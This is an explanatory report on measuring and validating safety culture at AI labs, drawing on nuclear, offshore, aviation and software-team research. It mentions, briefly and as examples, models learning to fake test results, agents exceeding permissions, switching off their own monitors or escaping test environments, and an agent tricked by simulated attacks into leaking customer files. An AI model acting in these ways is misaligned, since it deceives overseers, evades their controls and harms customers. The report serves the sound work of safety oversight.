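Three plausible units inside an AI lab are large training runs, launches and agent-hours (the total time AI agents spend working). Suppose a lab has 12 containment failures one year and 30 the next.

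| Unit | Amount in year 1 | Amount in year 2 | Failures per unit, year 1 | Failures per unit, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Launches | 3 | 8 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Millions of agent-hours | 2 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The lab's record has become much worse per training run and twice as good per agent-hour, and has barely changed per launch. All three calculations are correct. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that exposure is part of what an evaluation measures, so the lab has to decide what it wants to know before it picks a unit.

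Counting incidents per training run suits problems that arise while a model is learning, such as a badly designed reward that teaches it to fake test results. The lab would need to set a minimum run size, or thousands of small experiments would dominate the count and obscure the few runs that matter. Even then, a run with ten times the computing power of the last one would count as one run.

Launches are a suitable unit for measuring release decisions, such as the share of launches that went ahead with an evaluation unfinished. But many containment failures happen before release, so a rate per launch is a poor measure of them. The rate is also easy to manipulate, because a lab that splits one release into three minor versions cuts its failures per launch by two-thirds.

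Agent-hours are the closest equivalent to hours at the bench, and they are probably the best choice for containment failures. But a faster model can have more failures per agent-hour even if it has fewer failures on the same work. Suppose a new model needs one million agent-hours for work that took its predecessor two million, and failures fall from 40 to 30. Failures per million agent-hours then rise from 20 to 30. Counting completed tasks as well would show that failures per task had fallen.

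Access matters even more, because an agent that holds the passwords to a lab's main systems can do far more damage in an hour than one in a sealed test environment. If a lab reports one rate for both, it can improve the figure by running more agents in sealed environments. It should therefore report agent-hours separately for each level of access, and fix the categories before the year begins. To compare rates, two labs would also have to agree on details such as whether to count the time an agent spends waiting for a reply. Deciding how many failure-free hours a lab would need before it could call itself safe is a separate statistical problem, which nuclear plants have faced for longer.

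### Rewording the university surveys

A lab needs to know what its researchers do before an experiment, as well as how often things go wrong. The University of Maryland survey, which began in 2014, covered these preparations. Among supervisors, 92% said their laboratory required prior approval for new hazardous materials or procedures, compared with 68% of other researchers. The figures for documented hazard assessments of new procedures were 79% and 65%. Only 81 supervisors and 143 other researchers took part, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody could match supervisors with researchers from the same laboratory. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between laboratories, and some may arise because supervisors believe their laboratory has rules that their students don't know about.

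The University of California center later asked whether people consider safety procedures before a "new or scaled-up experiment". The two students at Texas Tech could truthfully have said yes. They had learned that small amounts of their compound did not explode on impact when wet, and they assumed that wetting would protect them from a larger amount too, but nobody with more experience had checked their reasoning.

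A version for an AI research team should therefore ask whether someone else reviewed the risks on a particular occasion: "Before my team last gave a model a new tool or much more computing power, someone outside the team reviewed the risks in writing." This would detect teams that scale up on their own judgment. The lab could then compare the date on each review with the start of the experiment to find reviews written afterwards. Neither check would show whether the review was any good, and both would miss experiments that nobody recognized as new.

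The statement about the supervisor's example needs more rewording. The University of Maryland's *Research Safety Results by Expectation* (2021) includes the statement that a supervisor "sets a good example of safety in the lab". In a chemistry laboratory, students can see whether the supervisor wears goggles. At Texas Tech, students and supervisors decided for themselves when to wear eye protection. AI researchers can observe much less of their manager's safety behavior, so a general question would mostly measure whether they like their manager.

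One replacement is "In the past six months, my manager has delayed or cut back an experiment because of a safety concern." This would measure whether managers accept slower or smaller experiments for the sake of safety, provided that staff can also answer "no concern arose". Another is "My manager's own experiments go through the same safety review as everyone else's." A low score would suggest that senior people exempt themselves from the rules.

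The lab should also ask managers matching questions. In a survey of 1,034 researchers by a University of California center, 89% of supervisors said they talked with their group about how to conduct experiments safely, but only 66% of trainees and staff said their supervisor did so with them. If an AI lab found a similar gap, some managers might be overestimating how much they discuss safety, while others might be raising it only in meetings that junior staff don't attend. The second problem is easier to fix, but both leave junior staff without an example to follow.

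## US nuclear plants and the testing of culture surveys without accidents

Universities cannot test a culture survey against accidents because they don't count their accidents. US nuclear plants keep thorough records, but serious accidents are too rare for such a test. Researchers from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the plants, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, therefore compared survey scores with less serious problems, such as emergency shutdowns. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) reports the results.

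### The survey of 63 plants

In the summer of 2010, the researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each plant to rate statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, yielding 2,876 usable questionnaires from 63 sites, which made up 97% of the country's operating plants. The researchers cut the 110 statements to 60 and grouped them by how similarly people answered them. This produced nine factors: management commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility for safety, questioning attitude, safety communication, personal responsibility for safety, the priority of safety over other goals, and training quality.

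They then averaged the answers for each plant and compared the averages with eleven measures of trouble. A correlation of −1 would mean that trouble fell in a perfectly straight line as scores rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation, which is one so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time.

| Measure of trouble | Same year (2010) | Following year (2011) |
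|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Concerns that staff took to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings traced to plant-wide causes | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Findings traced to human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings traced to poor identification or repair of problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring problems that the plant was not fixing adequately | −0.23 | −0.26* |
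| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Human error rate | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff injury rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Of the 22 correlations, 13 are significant, whereas chance would produce about one. Some of the measures overlap, but chance is still a poor explanation for the pattern. The relationships are modest, though. In the significant results, the two measures share from 7% to about 20% of their variation (the square of the correlation).

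The 2010 figures cover the whole calendar year, but staff answered the survey between June and August. Some of them had already been through that year's shutdowns, which could have lowered their scores. The 2011 figures avoid this problem, but the study did not adjust them for the 2010 results. A plant with unreliable equipment in 2010 probably still had it in 2011, so the survey scores may have predicted 2011 results partly because they reflected problems already present in 2010.

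Four measures correlated significantly with the survey only in the later year. Morrow and colleagues suggest that low scores may reveal problems that accumulate until the NRC has to respond. That is plausible, but the difference between the years is too small to show it. The correlation with the level of oversight was −0.23 in the earlier year and −0.30 in the later one, and with 63 plants either figure could easily be off by 0.1.

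The best evidence comes from the shutdowns and the chemical impurities. Both correlated with the survey results in both years, and neither depends on anyone's opinion of the plant's culture. The inspection findings are weaker evidence because inspectors decide which cause to assign to a finding, and the NRC regards those causes as related to safety culture. A correlation with these findings may mean only that two assessments of culture agree.

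The injury rate was the only measure that did not correlate significantly in either year. BP had judged Texas City by this kind of rate. If the nuclear researchers had tested their survey against injuries alone, they might have discarded it.

The study is less useful for deciding which parts of a culture matter most. Training quality correlated strongly with shutdowns in 2010 (−0.46) but hardly at all in 2011 (−0.09). When the researchers put all nine factors into one equation, it accounted for 52% of the variation in concerns taken to the NRC in 2010. But an equation with nine factors and only 63 plants will fit partly by luck, and a standard correction lowers the figure to 43%. The equation also implied that plants where safety had a higher priority had more such concerns, the reverse of the simple correlation. Such reversals are common when factors overlap heavily, as these did. An AI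 lab with far less data should test one overall score, or one factor chosen in advance.

### Leaks, and the limits of a warning

Oil and gas leaks are closer to disaster than emergency shutdowns, because a leak can ignite, as the vapor at Texas City did, while a shutdown means a safety system worked. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) compared the answers of 2,188 offshore workers at one oil and gas company with leaks on 28 installations. Installations with worse safety climate scores had more leaks in the 12 months after the survey, and the scores explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did. Worse scores also followed more leaks in the 12 months before the survey, which raises the usual question of whether workers' answers anticipated later leaks or reflected earlier ones.

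A much larger study by Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues used answers from 49,500 offshore workers in eight surveys between 2001 and 2015. It found only "some support" for the idea that safety climate predicts leaks and spills.

Even a real correlation across many installations may give the manager of one installation little warning. *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk* (Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen, 2016) examined survey data from before three major close calls in the Norwegian offshore industry. Only one of the three installations had scored worse than the industry average a year earlier. The trends were so slight that the researchers doubted managers would have acted on them.

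This result is compatible with the nuclear study. Suppose plants' scores and shutdown rates both followed a bell curve, with a correlation of −0.37. About 62% of the plants in the lower-scoring half would be in the half with higher shutdown rates, compared with 50% if scores and shutdown rates were unrelated. That might help a regulator decide which plants to inspect first, but it would be a weak reason to close a particular plant and an even weaker reason to leave one alone.

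Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant owned by FirstEnergy, shows that the official record can be wrong as well. In early 2002 workers found that boric acid had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC gave the finding its most serious rating, red, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Because there was no accident, an accident count would class the plant as safe. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a lessons-learned summary, says that a task force judged the near miss preventable. The owner had not ensured that safety issues received appropriate attention, and the NRC had failed to use information available to it when it assessed the plant's performance.

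When researchers test a survey against official ratings, any mistakes in those ratings carry over into the results. In a 2001 validation study, a survey that correctly detected a poor culture at Davis-Besse would have disagreed with an assessment that left out known warnings, and the researchers would have counted the disagreement against the survey.

The NRC then made culture a condition of reopening. Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) reports an independent evaluation that FirstEnergy commissioned. By late 2003 the company had replaced the lid and finished other repairs, but the NRC still withheld permission to restart because the culture had not recovered enough, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC*. The NRC later reviewed 20 outside assessments of the plant and was satisfied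 only in 2009 that the company had fixed its organizational problems. It had no survey score it could use to decide when to stop, and even in 2014 Morrow and colleagues wrote that nobody had established a threshold for a healthy safety culture.

### The arithmetic for AI labs

AI labs cannot repeat the nuclear study with catastrophes as the outcome, and waiting a few years will not help much. After 36 lab-years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on each lab's yearly risk is nearly 8%, and after 50 it would still be about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of lab-years approximates this bound, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

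Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 lab-years, or 25 years for the twelve developers that METR counted. Lowering it to 0.1% would take them 250 years. The calculation also favors the labs because it assumes that the risk stays constant. A safe year with a weak model is weak evidence about the next year with a much stronger one.

By the same rule, a lab needs three million agent-hours without a containment failure to show with 95% confidence that its agents have fewer than one such failure per million agent-hours. If one failure occurs, it needs about 4.7 million. A busy lab could log that many hours in months, which is a good reason to study containment failures rather than catastrophes. It would still have to restart the count after a major change to the model or its access.

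Comparing labs with one another brings a second problem, because a correlation must be larger to be distinguishable from chance when a study includes fewer organizations.

| Organizations compared | Smallest statistically significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 13 | 0.55 |
| 28 | 0.37 |
| 63 | 0.25 |

If the nuclear survey had covered only ten plants, none of the correlations between its overall score and plant performance would have been significant. Morrow and colleagues describe an earlier offshore study with the same problem. Its correlations were in the expected direction, but with only 13 installations, none was significant.

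If the true correlation between culture scores and trouble at AI labs were as strong as the nuclear figure for shutdowns in 2010 (0.37, ignoring the sign), a study of ten labs would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting it. Researchers would need about 55 labs for an 80% chance. A significant result from ten labs would also overstate the true correlation, because in a sample that small an observed correlation must be at least 0.63 to be significant.

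Surveying the same ten labs annually for five years would produce 50 sets of results, but they would not be independent. Each lab would keep many of the same executives, security systems and habits, so its results would be similar from year to year.

### Intermediate outcomes and comparisons between teams

A lab can instead test a culture measure against failures that happen often enough to count. The nearest equivalents of emergency shutdowns and leaks at a nuclear plant are monitors that stop working, safeguard bypasses that stay open and agents that exceed their permissions. Failures that software records automatically are best for this test, because the record doesn't depend on a team's willingness to report them or on a reviewer's opinion of the team.

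But nobody has shown how closely these failures track catastrophic risk. Suppose a survey's scores correlate at 0.37 with barrier failures, and barrier failures correlate at 0.5 with catastrophic risk. If the survey is related to catastrophic risk only through those failures, its correlation with that risk is 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.19. If a lab chose failures unrelated to catastrophic risk, its survey could pass the test and still be useless for assessing that risk.

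Comparing teams within one lab solves the problem of having few labs to study, since a large lab may have 60 teams. Morrow and colleagues cite a study of a single manufacturer in which work groups' safety climate predicted minor injuries over the next five months. In a second study they cite, which followed work groups for five years, safety behavior predicted accidents in the following year but safety climate did not. This is some reason to prefer records of what people do to climate surveys.

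Payne, Véchot and Ashraf (2023) report a less encouraging result in *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*. They surveyed 748 people in 36 departments of an oil and gas company in the Middle East, using some questions modeled on the Baker Panel's, and compared the answers with 12 years of records, including 940 process safety events. General safety climate had no significant relationship with events in any year. Process safety climate had one in 2010, 2011 and 2013, but in the unexpected direction, since departments with more events in those years had better scores in 2018.

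Payne and colleagues suggest that the company had responded to those events by improving safety, which then raised the scores. A simpler explanation is that some departments do more hazardous work than others. The questions behind the result were mainly about "tool box talks", short safety discussions before a job. Departments that run dangerous equipment probably hold more of these talks and also have more events, whatever their culture is like. Payne and colleagues did not adjust their event counts for the amount of hazardous work in each department, and no more than 13 departments had any events in a given year.

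The records had other faults that an AI lab could easily reproduce. The company often assigned an event to the department responsible for fixing it, even if it happened elsewhere. Another 387 events had no department listed, and reorganizations made departments hard to track over time. Before an AI lab compares teams, it should record where each failure began, who had to repair it and how many agent-hours the team ran at each level of access.

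Small teams also give unreliable averages. The nuclear study's variance test implies that only about 6% of the variation in individual survey scores came from differences between plants, and the rest from differences among people at the same plant. The plant averages were still fairly stable because each included about 46 people. If AI teams differed from one another as much as the plants did but had only eight respondents each, the extra noise would shrink a correlation of −0.37 to about −0.25, and a lab with 63 teams would fail to detect it about half the time. Pooling several surveys of the same team would help if its members stayed.

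Comparing teams within a lab cannot reveal a fault that all of them share. If the chief executive overrides safety objections before every launch, the comparison shows no difference because every team works under the same executive. This seriously limits the method at AI labs, where a few people make the most dangerous decisions. To assess those decisions, a lab needs to compare itself with other labs, even if there are only a handful.

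### Changes over time and known groups

Following the same teams over time controls for some of the permanent differences between them, such as how dangerous their work is. A lab might check whether a team's monitors fail less often after its survey score rises. But scores fluctuate even when the culture doesn't change. If 46 people answered the nuclear survey one year and a different 46 the next, the plant's average could move by about 0.3 points through sampling alone. Real improvement may also be slow to appear. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that it can lag up to two years behind the effort to bring it about. By then, an AI lab may have replaced its models, tools and much of its staff.

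A better design is to introduce a change to different teams at different times. For example, a lab could draw lots to choose 30 of its 60 teams, give them a new right to pause agents without a manager's approval, and give the same right to the rest three months later. If the survey measures what it should, scores on the relevant questions and the number of justified pauses should both rise first in the teams that got the right first. Because the teams are chosen at random, a new model or a bad news story is likely to affect both halves alike. However, if nobody uses the new right, the lab will not learn anything about its survey.

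A known-groups test checks whether a measure can distinguish groups that other evidence has shown to differ. An AI lab could survey five teams that repeatedly skipped safety reviews and five that never did, and see whether the first five score lower. The test takes little work, and a survey that fails it is probably not worth developing further. Passing is less conclusive, because telling the extremes apart is easier than ranking ordinary teams.

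By 2003 everyone at Davis-Besse knew that the plant was in trouble, so finding a poor culture there would have been weak evidence that a survey works. A lab should therefore pick its groups using records that the teams have not yet seen, and survey them before anyone is reprimanded.

### Planted events, expert judgment and past incidents

A lab can stage failures instead of waiting for them. A small group could insert a false log entry showing that an agent had switched off its own monitor, then record whether anyone reports it and how long that takes. The lab would know how many failures it had planted, unlike the number of real ones, so it could calculate the share that staff missed.

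The lab would need to plant many events to estimate a team's detection rate precisely. If a team reports eight of ten planted events, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. If it reports 40 of 50, the range narrows to between 66% and 90%. Fifty false alarms would be a nuisance for one team, so most labs would have to combine results from several teams or spread the events over a year or more.

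Staff also learn to recognize tests, and may come to dismiss a real alarm as another one. The lab should tell everyone that the program exists, without saying when tests will happen, and should model each planted event on something that has really happened. Reporting a strange log entry in an ordinary week disrupts nobody's work, but the reports that matter most are the ones that would delay a launch. The lab should therefore plant some events in the week before a launch decision, and tell one executive about the test so that a false alarm does not cause a real delay. Planted events are still probably the most informative test a single lab can run, because they measure behavior directly and nobody has to be harmed.

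Expert judgment is easier to arrange. Experienced assessors could interview staff and rank the teams without seeing the survey results, and the lab could compare their ranking with the survey's. The lab should use at least two assessors who work separately, because if they disagree, their rankings can't validate the survey. Even if they agree, they may be repeating the same gossip about which teams are careful. Several groups can make the same mistake, as at Davis-Besse, where the owner, the regulator and the industry all failed to follow up on relevant experience from other plants.

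Past incidents are a final source of evidence, if the lab kept survey results from before they happened. Kvalheim and colleagues used such data, but they had only three close calls, too few for a firm conclusion. An AI lab may have more incidents to work with if it includes minor ones. Hindsight can bias the analysis, because a reviewer who knows that an agent escaped its test environment is likely to read earlier complaints as warnings.

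Blind scoring reduces that danger. Someone outside the review would prepare a file on each case that stops before the outcome and omits the names of the team and its managers. Half of the files would describe similar work that ended well. Two reviewers would score how staff handled doubts and warnings, and the lab would compare those scores with the outcomes and the old surveys only after the scoring was finished. If the reviewers rate the harmless cases as badly as the others, the supposed warning signs are ordinary features of work at the lab. The method still depends on what people wrote down, so a team that discouraged written complaints may have the fewest problems on file.

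### When nearly everyone agrees

A survey can also fail before anyone compares it with an outcome, if nearly everyone chooses the highest ratings. Because of this ceiling effect, the scale cannot distinguish good from excellent, or honest enthusiasm from politeness. The nuclear survey's factor for personal responsibility averaged 6.54 out of 7 with a standard deviation of 0.52, so the average was less than one standard deviation below the top of the scale. This factor was unrelated to most of the performance measures.

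The wording probably explains much of it. One of the statements was "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", which hardly anyone at a nuclear plant would deny. Morrow and colleagues note that people tend to rate their own safety attitudes more favorably than their coworkers' or their organization's. Management commitment, whose statements were about other people, averaged 5.07 and had about twice the spread.

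Ceiling effects should be a particular worry for a survey of organizations that already consider themselves safe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, developed such a survey for what its title calls "high-performing aviation organizations" and tried it on part of its own workforce in late 2023. Worthington and colleagues began with more than 700 questions from existing surveys. They kept 75, covering ten traits of a good safety culture, after experts judged whether each question measured the right thing and staff representatives judged whether employees could understand and answer it. Neither step checked whether answers would vary, and even a relevant, clear question is useless if everyone agrees with it.

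The way the FAA ran the survey made this hard to check afterwards. To save time, each person answered only two randomly chosen questions per trait, and the median respondent finished in 7.6 minutes. With 2,879 respondents, a response rate of 37.2%, the FAA still got plenty of answers to each question. But the researchers could not validate the survey statistically, because that requires the same people to answer many of the same questions. The trait for leaders' responsibility had 12 questions, which form 66 possible pairs, so only about 44 people would have answered any given pair. At an AI lab with 1,000 staff and the same response rate, only five or six would have.

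The researchers strongly recommended giving everyone the full survey next time. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) also notes that the FAA developed the survey too quickly for extensive statistical testing. It says that survey scores are the least important part of a culture assessment, and that their main benefit is to start conversations about safety. The FAA's *2024 AVS Safety Culture Assessment DMP* (2025) states that the agency is withholding data from the next round, its 2024 assessment, from outsiders to protect employees.

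How a survey scores "don't know" answers can also hide a ceiling effect. In the published ratings of the FAA survey's usability, one question on a five-point scale has an average of 1.09 and a standard deviation of 1.02. That is impossible if every answer was between 1 and 5, so the calculation probably counted "don't know" as zero. If a lab did this with its culture questions, an item that every informed person rated 5 would average only 4 when a fifth of the staff didn't know. Opinion would seem divided, when in fact many people lacked the information to answer.

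An AI lab should therefore test its questions on a few dozen people and look at the full spread of answers before using the questions in a survey. If 90% agree with "I take AI safety seriously", the lab should drop the statement or replace it with a harder one about a recent event, such as "The last time my team found a safety problem close to a deadline, we moved the deadline." Answers of "this has not happened" should not count toward the average. Some statements will still get near-unanimous answers after careful rewording, because staff really do agree. The lab can keep those statements to detect a collapse in agreement, but it cannot use them to rank teams.

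## Software teams and surveys of openness and blame

Software companies use culture surveys that cover how teams handle mistakes and bad news. An AI lab could adopt these more easily than surveys from refineries or nuclear plants, because most of its staff work the way software engineers do and would understand the questions. But researchers tested the software surveys against delivery speed and customer satisfaction, neither of which measures safety.

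### Westrum's three types and DORA's six statements

The sociologist Ron Westrum, who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and health care, sorted organizations by how they handle information. In a pathological organization, people punish whoever brings bad news, look for a scapegoat after a failure, and use information to gain power. In a bureaucratic organization, departments protect their rules and territory, and people are more likely to ignore bad news than to punish whoever brings it. In a generative organization, people focus on the mission, train staff to bring bad news, and investigate failures. If a tester found that a model's safety filter had stopped working, a pathological lab might move the tester to another project, a bureaucratic one might say that filters are another department's responsibility, and a generative one would try to learn why nobody had noticed sooner.

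DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google Cloud program that studies software teams, turned the typology into a questionnaire. DORA's *Generative organizational culture* lists six statements that staff rate from 1 (strongly disagree) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly agree). Five cover whether the team looks for information, shares responsibilities, rewards collaboration across functions, welcomes new ideas, and treats failures mainly as chances to improve the system. The other covers whether people can deliver bad news without punishment. The average of the six ratings is the team's culture score.

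DORA found that higher culture scores predict better software delivery and organizational performance. DORA's *Your software delivery performance* adds lower burnout to these outcomes. However, DORA's respondents largely report their own delivery figures and also rate their culture, so an engineer who likes the job may give overly favorable answers about both.

Averaging can hide the answer a safety assessor most needs. A team that rates the bad-news statement 1 and the other five statements 7 still scores 6 out of 7. The bad-news statement is also easy to satisfy because it covers only punishment. Westrum's bureaucratic organizations neglect messengers without punishing them, so a tester whose warnings go unanswered for months could truthfully choose 7.

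Most of the six statements begin "On my team", whereas DORA's *Survey Questions* has people rate "my organization". An AI lab should use both versions and report the results separately, since researchers may trust their own team but doubt the executives who decide on launches.

DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data for DORA's latest annual report, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. They concluded that AI amplifies the strengths of good organizations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, adds that AI helps teams deliver more software but often makes delivery less stable. An AI lab whose engineers rely on coding agents could therefore look more productive while its systems become less dependable.

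*DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA is skipping its 2026 survey and doing more qualitative and observational research. The only source for this is Circei, who runs the software company Waydev. A lab that adopts the six statements will therefore have no new industry figures to compare itself with. This matters little, because being more open than the average software company would not make a lab safe.

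### Edmondson's seven statements

Psychological safety (whether people feel safe speaking up) has its own questionnaire, which Edmondson developed in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. After observing meetings and interviewing staff, Edmondson surveyed the company's teams and received answers from 427 people in 51 teams, a response rate of 86%.

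Respondents to Edmondson's survey rated seven statements on a 7-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Three describe an unsafe team, in which people hold mistakes against each other, reject others for being different and are hard to ask for help. The other four describe a safe team, whose members can raise difficult problems and take risks, don't deliberately undermine each other and use each other's skills. Edmondson mixed positive and negative statements to offset the habit of agreeing with everything. All six of DORA's statements are positive, so a respondent who rushes through and chooses "strongly agree" every time gives the team a perfect score.

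Edmondson also surveyed managers outside each team who received its work. Psychological safety had a correlation of 0.80 with the team's own ratings of its learning behavior, such as seeking feedback and discussing errors, and 0.60 with the outside managers' ratings. Some of the drop is probably because people who like their team tend to praise everything about it, and some may be because outsiders see little of a team's daily work. Even 0.60 is a stronger relationship than any between overall survey scores and plant performance in the nuclear study.

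Teams with more psychological safety also got better performance ratings from the outside managers (a correlation of 0.47). Edmondson's analysis suggests that they did better because they learned more. But the study covered one company at one point in time, and Edmondson does not claim to have shown cause and effect.

Performance in this study meant satisfying the people who used the team's work. That is a poor standard for a team that evaluates dangerous models. A team whose main customer is the product group might earn excellent ratings by finishing every evaluation before the launch date, even if those evaluations missed serious problems.

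The questionnaire has one clear advantage for comparing teams within a lab. About 39% of the variation in individual answers came from differences between teams, compared with about 6% from differences between plants in the nuclear survey. If teams at an AI lab differ as much as the furniture maker's did, averaging the answers of eight people per team would distinguish the teams more reliably than averaging the answers of 46 people per plant distinguished the nuclear plants.

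Google made the idea famous among software engineers through Project Aristotle, a study of 180 of its own teams, 115 in engineering and 65 in sales. According to Google's *Understand team effectiveness* (2015), the researchers considered judging teams by lines of code written or bugs fixed. They rejected both measures because more code is not necessarily better and a team that fixes more bugs may have created more of them. They instead used ratings by executives, team leaders and team members, along with sales against quarterly targets.

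Project Aristotle's researchers tried more than 35 statistical models on hundreds of variables and ranked psychological safety first among five features of effective teams. With so many variables and only 180 teams, some relationships will appear by chance. The researchers reduced this risk by looking for factors that affected several outcomes and appeared in different kinds of team. But three of the four outcomes were opinions and the fourth was sales, so the project provides no evidence that psychological safety prevents accidents.

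### The blameless postmortem

Software companies also write postmortems, which show how people respond to failure. A postmortem describes an incident, its causes and the repairs that should prevent a repeat. In a blameless postmortem, the writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and they look for faults in the system instead. Companies do this on the theory that people who expect public shame will hide what happened.

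*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's first book on keeping services reliable, describes the postmortem process. A later Google chapter with the same title adds details of how the company tracks repairs. Each step of the process leaves evidence that an assessor can check.

| Step | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|
| Before any incident, the company decides what will require a postmortem, such as lost data or a monitoring failure | Incidents that met the criteria but have no postmortem |
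| One owner writes a draft with help from the people involved | Days between the incident and the draft |
| Senior engineers judge whether the draft explains the causes and proposes suitable repairs | Drafts that nobody reviewed |
| The owner shares the final version widely and stores it in a searchable archive | Whether other teams can find it |
| Each repair gets an owner, a priority and a tracking number | The share of urgent repairs finished, and how long they took |

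Counting repeat incidents in these records can hide how much a company has learned, because repairs may make an incident smaller without preventing it. In one Google incident, engineers retried a routine job for retiring old machines, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as a list of every machine of a certain type. Within minutes it erased the disks of all those machines worldwide. Reinstalling them took two days, but few users noticed because Google had enough spare capacity. Three years later, repairs from the first postmortem made a similar incident much smaller.

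The number of postmortems is ambiguous, because a team may write many if its systems are fragile or if it is honest about failures. Similarly, some hospital teams in Edmondson's earlier research discussed their drug errors while others kept quiet about them. Rewards can also distort the count of finished repairs. Twice a year, Google holds a week in which the engineers who complete the most repairs get small prizes, and the quickest way to win is to choose easy ones. A lab should therefore report urgent repairs separately.

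Blameless language can also hide a warning that managers rejected. Google gives the example of a vice president who asks after an outage why nobody listened to the person who "must have known" the plan was bad. It recommends asking instead a general question about warning signs and why "we" might have dismissed them. The rephrased question probably encourages people to talk, but an assessor measuring escalation needs to know whether someone objected, when, and which position had the authority to act. A lab's postmortem can record this without naming anyone or calling the decision foolish.

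Google credits its postmortems with reducing outages but offers no comparison with teams that don't write them. Postmortems are still good evidence for an assessor, who can see from them whether people made repairs and whether they felt able to speak up.

### Failures that a lab cannot roll back

At a company meeting in 2014, a Google engineer described releasing a change that took down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer had reversed the change immediately, which prevented a much longer outage. Colleagues awarded the engineer two bonuses, and an audience of thousands, including Google's founders, applauded.

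The applause made sense because the engineer could undo the failure. DORA's measures of success also suit work whose failures can be undone. DORA's *ROI of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) still divides delivery performance into the throughput of software changes and their instability. A team does well on these measures if it releases often and its changes rarely cause trouble. The measures do not distinguish a fault that interrupts users' work for four minutes from one that does permanent harm.

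AI labs can roll back many failures too. If an update makes a chatbot rude, the lab can restore the previous version. But it cannot recover model weights once thieves have copied them or the lab has published them. It cannot withdraw instructions for making a pathogen from someone who has saved them. If an agent sends private files to a stranger or damages another company's computers, switching off the agent only prevents further harm.

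Ordinary software can also do permanent harm, for example by leaking medical records, so the difference is one of degree. But most of the failures AI labs fear are irreversible, which is the main reason to object when a lab relies on trial and error, as Robinson said OpenAI does.

A hypothetical ten-person team is about to launch an agent that handles customers' documents. The team averages 6.5 out of 7 on both DORA's and Edmondson's survey statements. On Monday, a tester reports that 3 of 40 simulated attacks tricked the agent into revealing another customer's private files. The manager thanks the tester and calls a meeting, where everyone speaks freely. They agree that real attacks will be rare and that they can withdraw the agent within minutes if anything goes wrong. They schedule a fix for the following month and launch on Thursday.

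Attackers make 80 attempts on the first day. If these succeed as often as the simulated attempts did, six customers lose private files before the team notices the problem that evening. The team then withdraws the agent and writes an excellent blameless postmortem.

Every survey answer could have been honest, since the team looked for information, welcomed bad news and treated the failure as a chance to improve. But it had not agreed before the test on how many successful attacks would delay the launch. The team's goal was to launch on Thursday, and Westrum acknowledged that good information flow helps an organization achieve whatever goals it has.

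An AI lab should start its postmortems earlier than a software company would, and require one for any safeguard failure during testing that could have caused irreversible harm after launch, even though no customer was affected. The lab should also compare the dates of repairs with the dates of launches. A team that has finished 18 of 20 repairs by launch day has a completion rate of 90%, but that is not good enough if both unfinished repairs concern the filter that protects private files.

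### Rewording four statements

An AI lab can reword the existing statements to fit its own work, but each statement also needs a companion question about the hazard itself. The first two rows below adapt DORA's statements and the last two adapt Edmondson's.

| Original idea | Version for an AI lab | Question about the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| People can deliver bad news without punishment | "When someone on my team reports a worrying evaluation result, a person who can delay the launch replies." | "What result on our latest evaluation would have delayed the launch?" |
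| The team treats failures as chances to improve | "My team investigates safeguard failures found in testing as thoroughly as failures that affect users." | "Which known safeguard failures will still be open when we launch?" |
| It is safe to take a risk on this team | "I can say that a model is not ready to launch without harming my career." | "Which harms from this model could we not undo after launch?" |
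| People hold mistakes against you | "If I admit that I gave an agent too much access, my team will hold it against me." | "How would we find out if an agent on my project had too much access?" |

The third row corrects a serious ambiguity in the word "risk". Edmondson meant interpersonal risks, such as admitting ignorance or disagreeing with a manager. Staff at an AI lab could easily think of technical risks instead, such as launching a model before its evaluations are complete. A reckless team might then score well on the original statement because nobody there objects to recklessness. Before using any version, the lab should ask a couple of dozen staff what kind of risk they had in mind when they read it.

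The questions in the last column are open-ended, so the lab should check the answers against documents instead of averaging them. If five members of a team name five different results that would have delayed the launch, the team probably had no agreed limit. If all five name the same result, the assessor can check whether someone wrote it in the evaluation plan before the test. In the example above, the tester could have rated the team 7 for openness and still been unable to name a result that would have delayed the launch.

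DORA advises making only minor changes to its statements, because larger ones can alter their statistical properties. Most of the versions above change the wording more than that, so a lab could not assume that DORA's or Edmondson's findings apply to the reworded statements. It could keep the original statements in the survey for a year or two and test both sets against the same records, such as how long urgent repairs stay open. If the original statements predict those delays just as well, the lab can drop the reworded ones, keeping only the questions about hazards.

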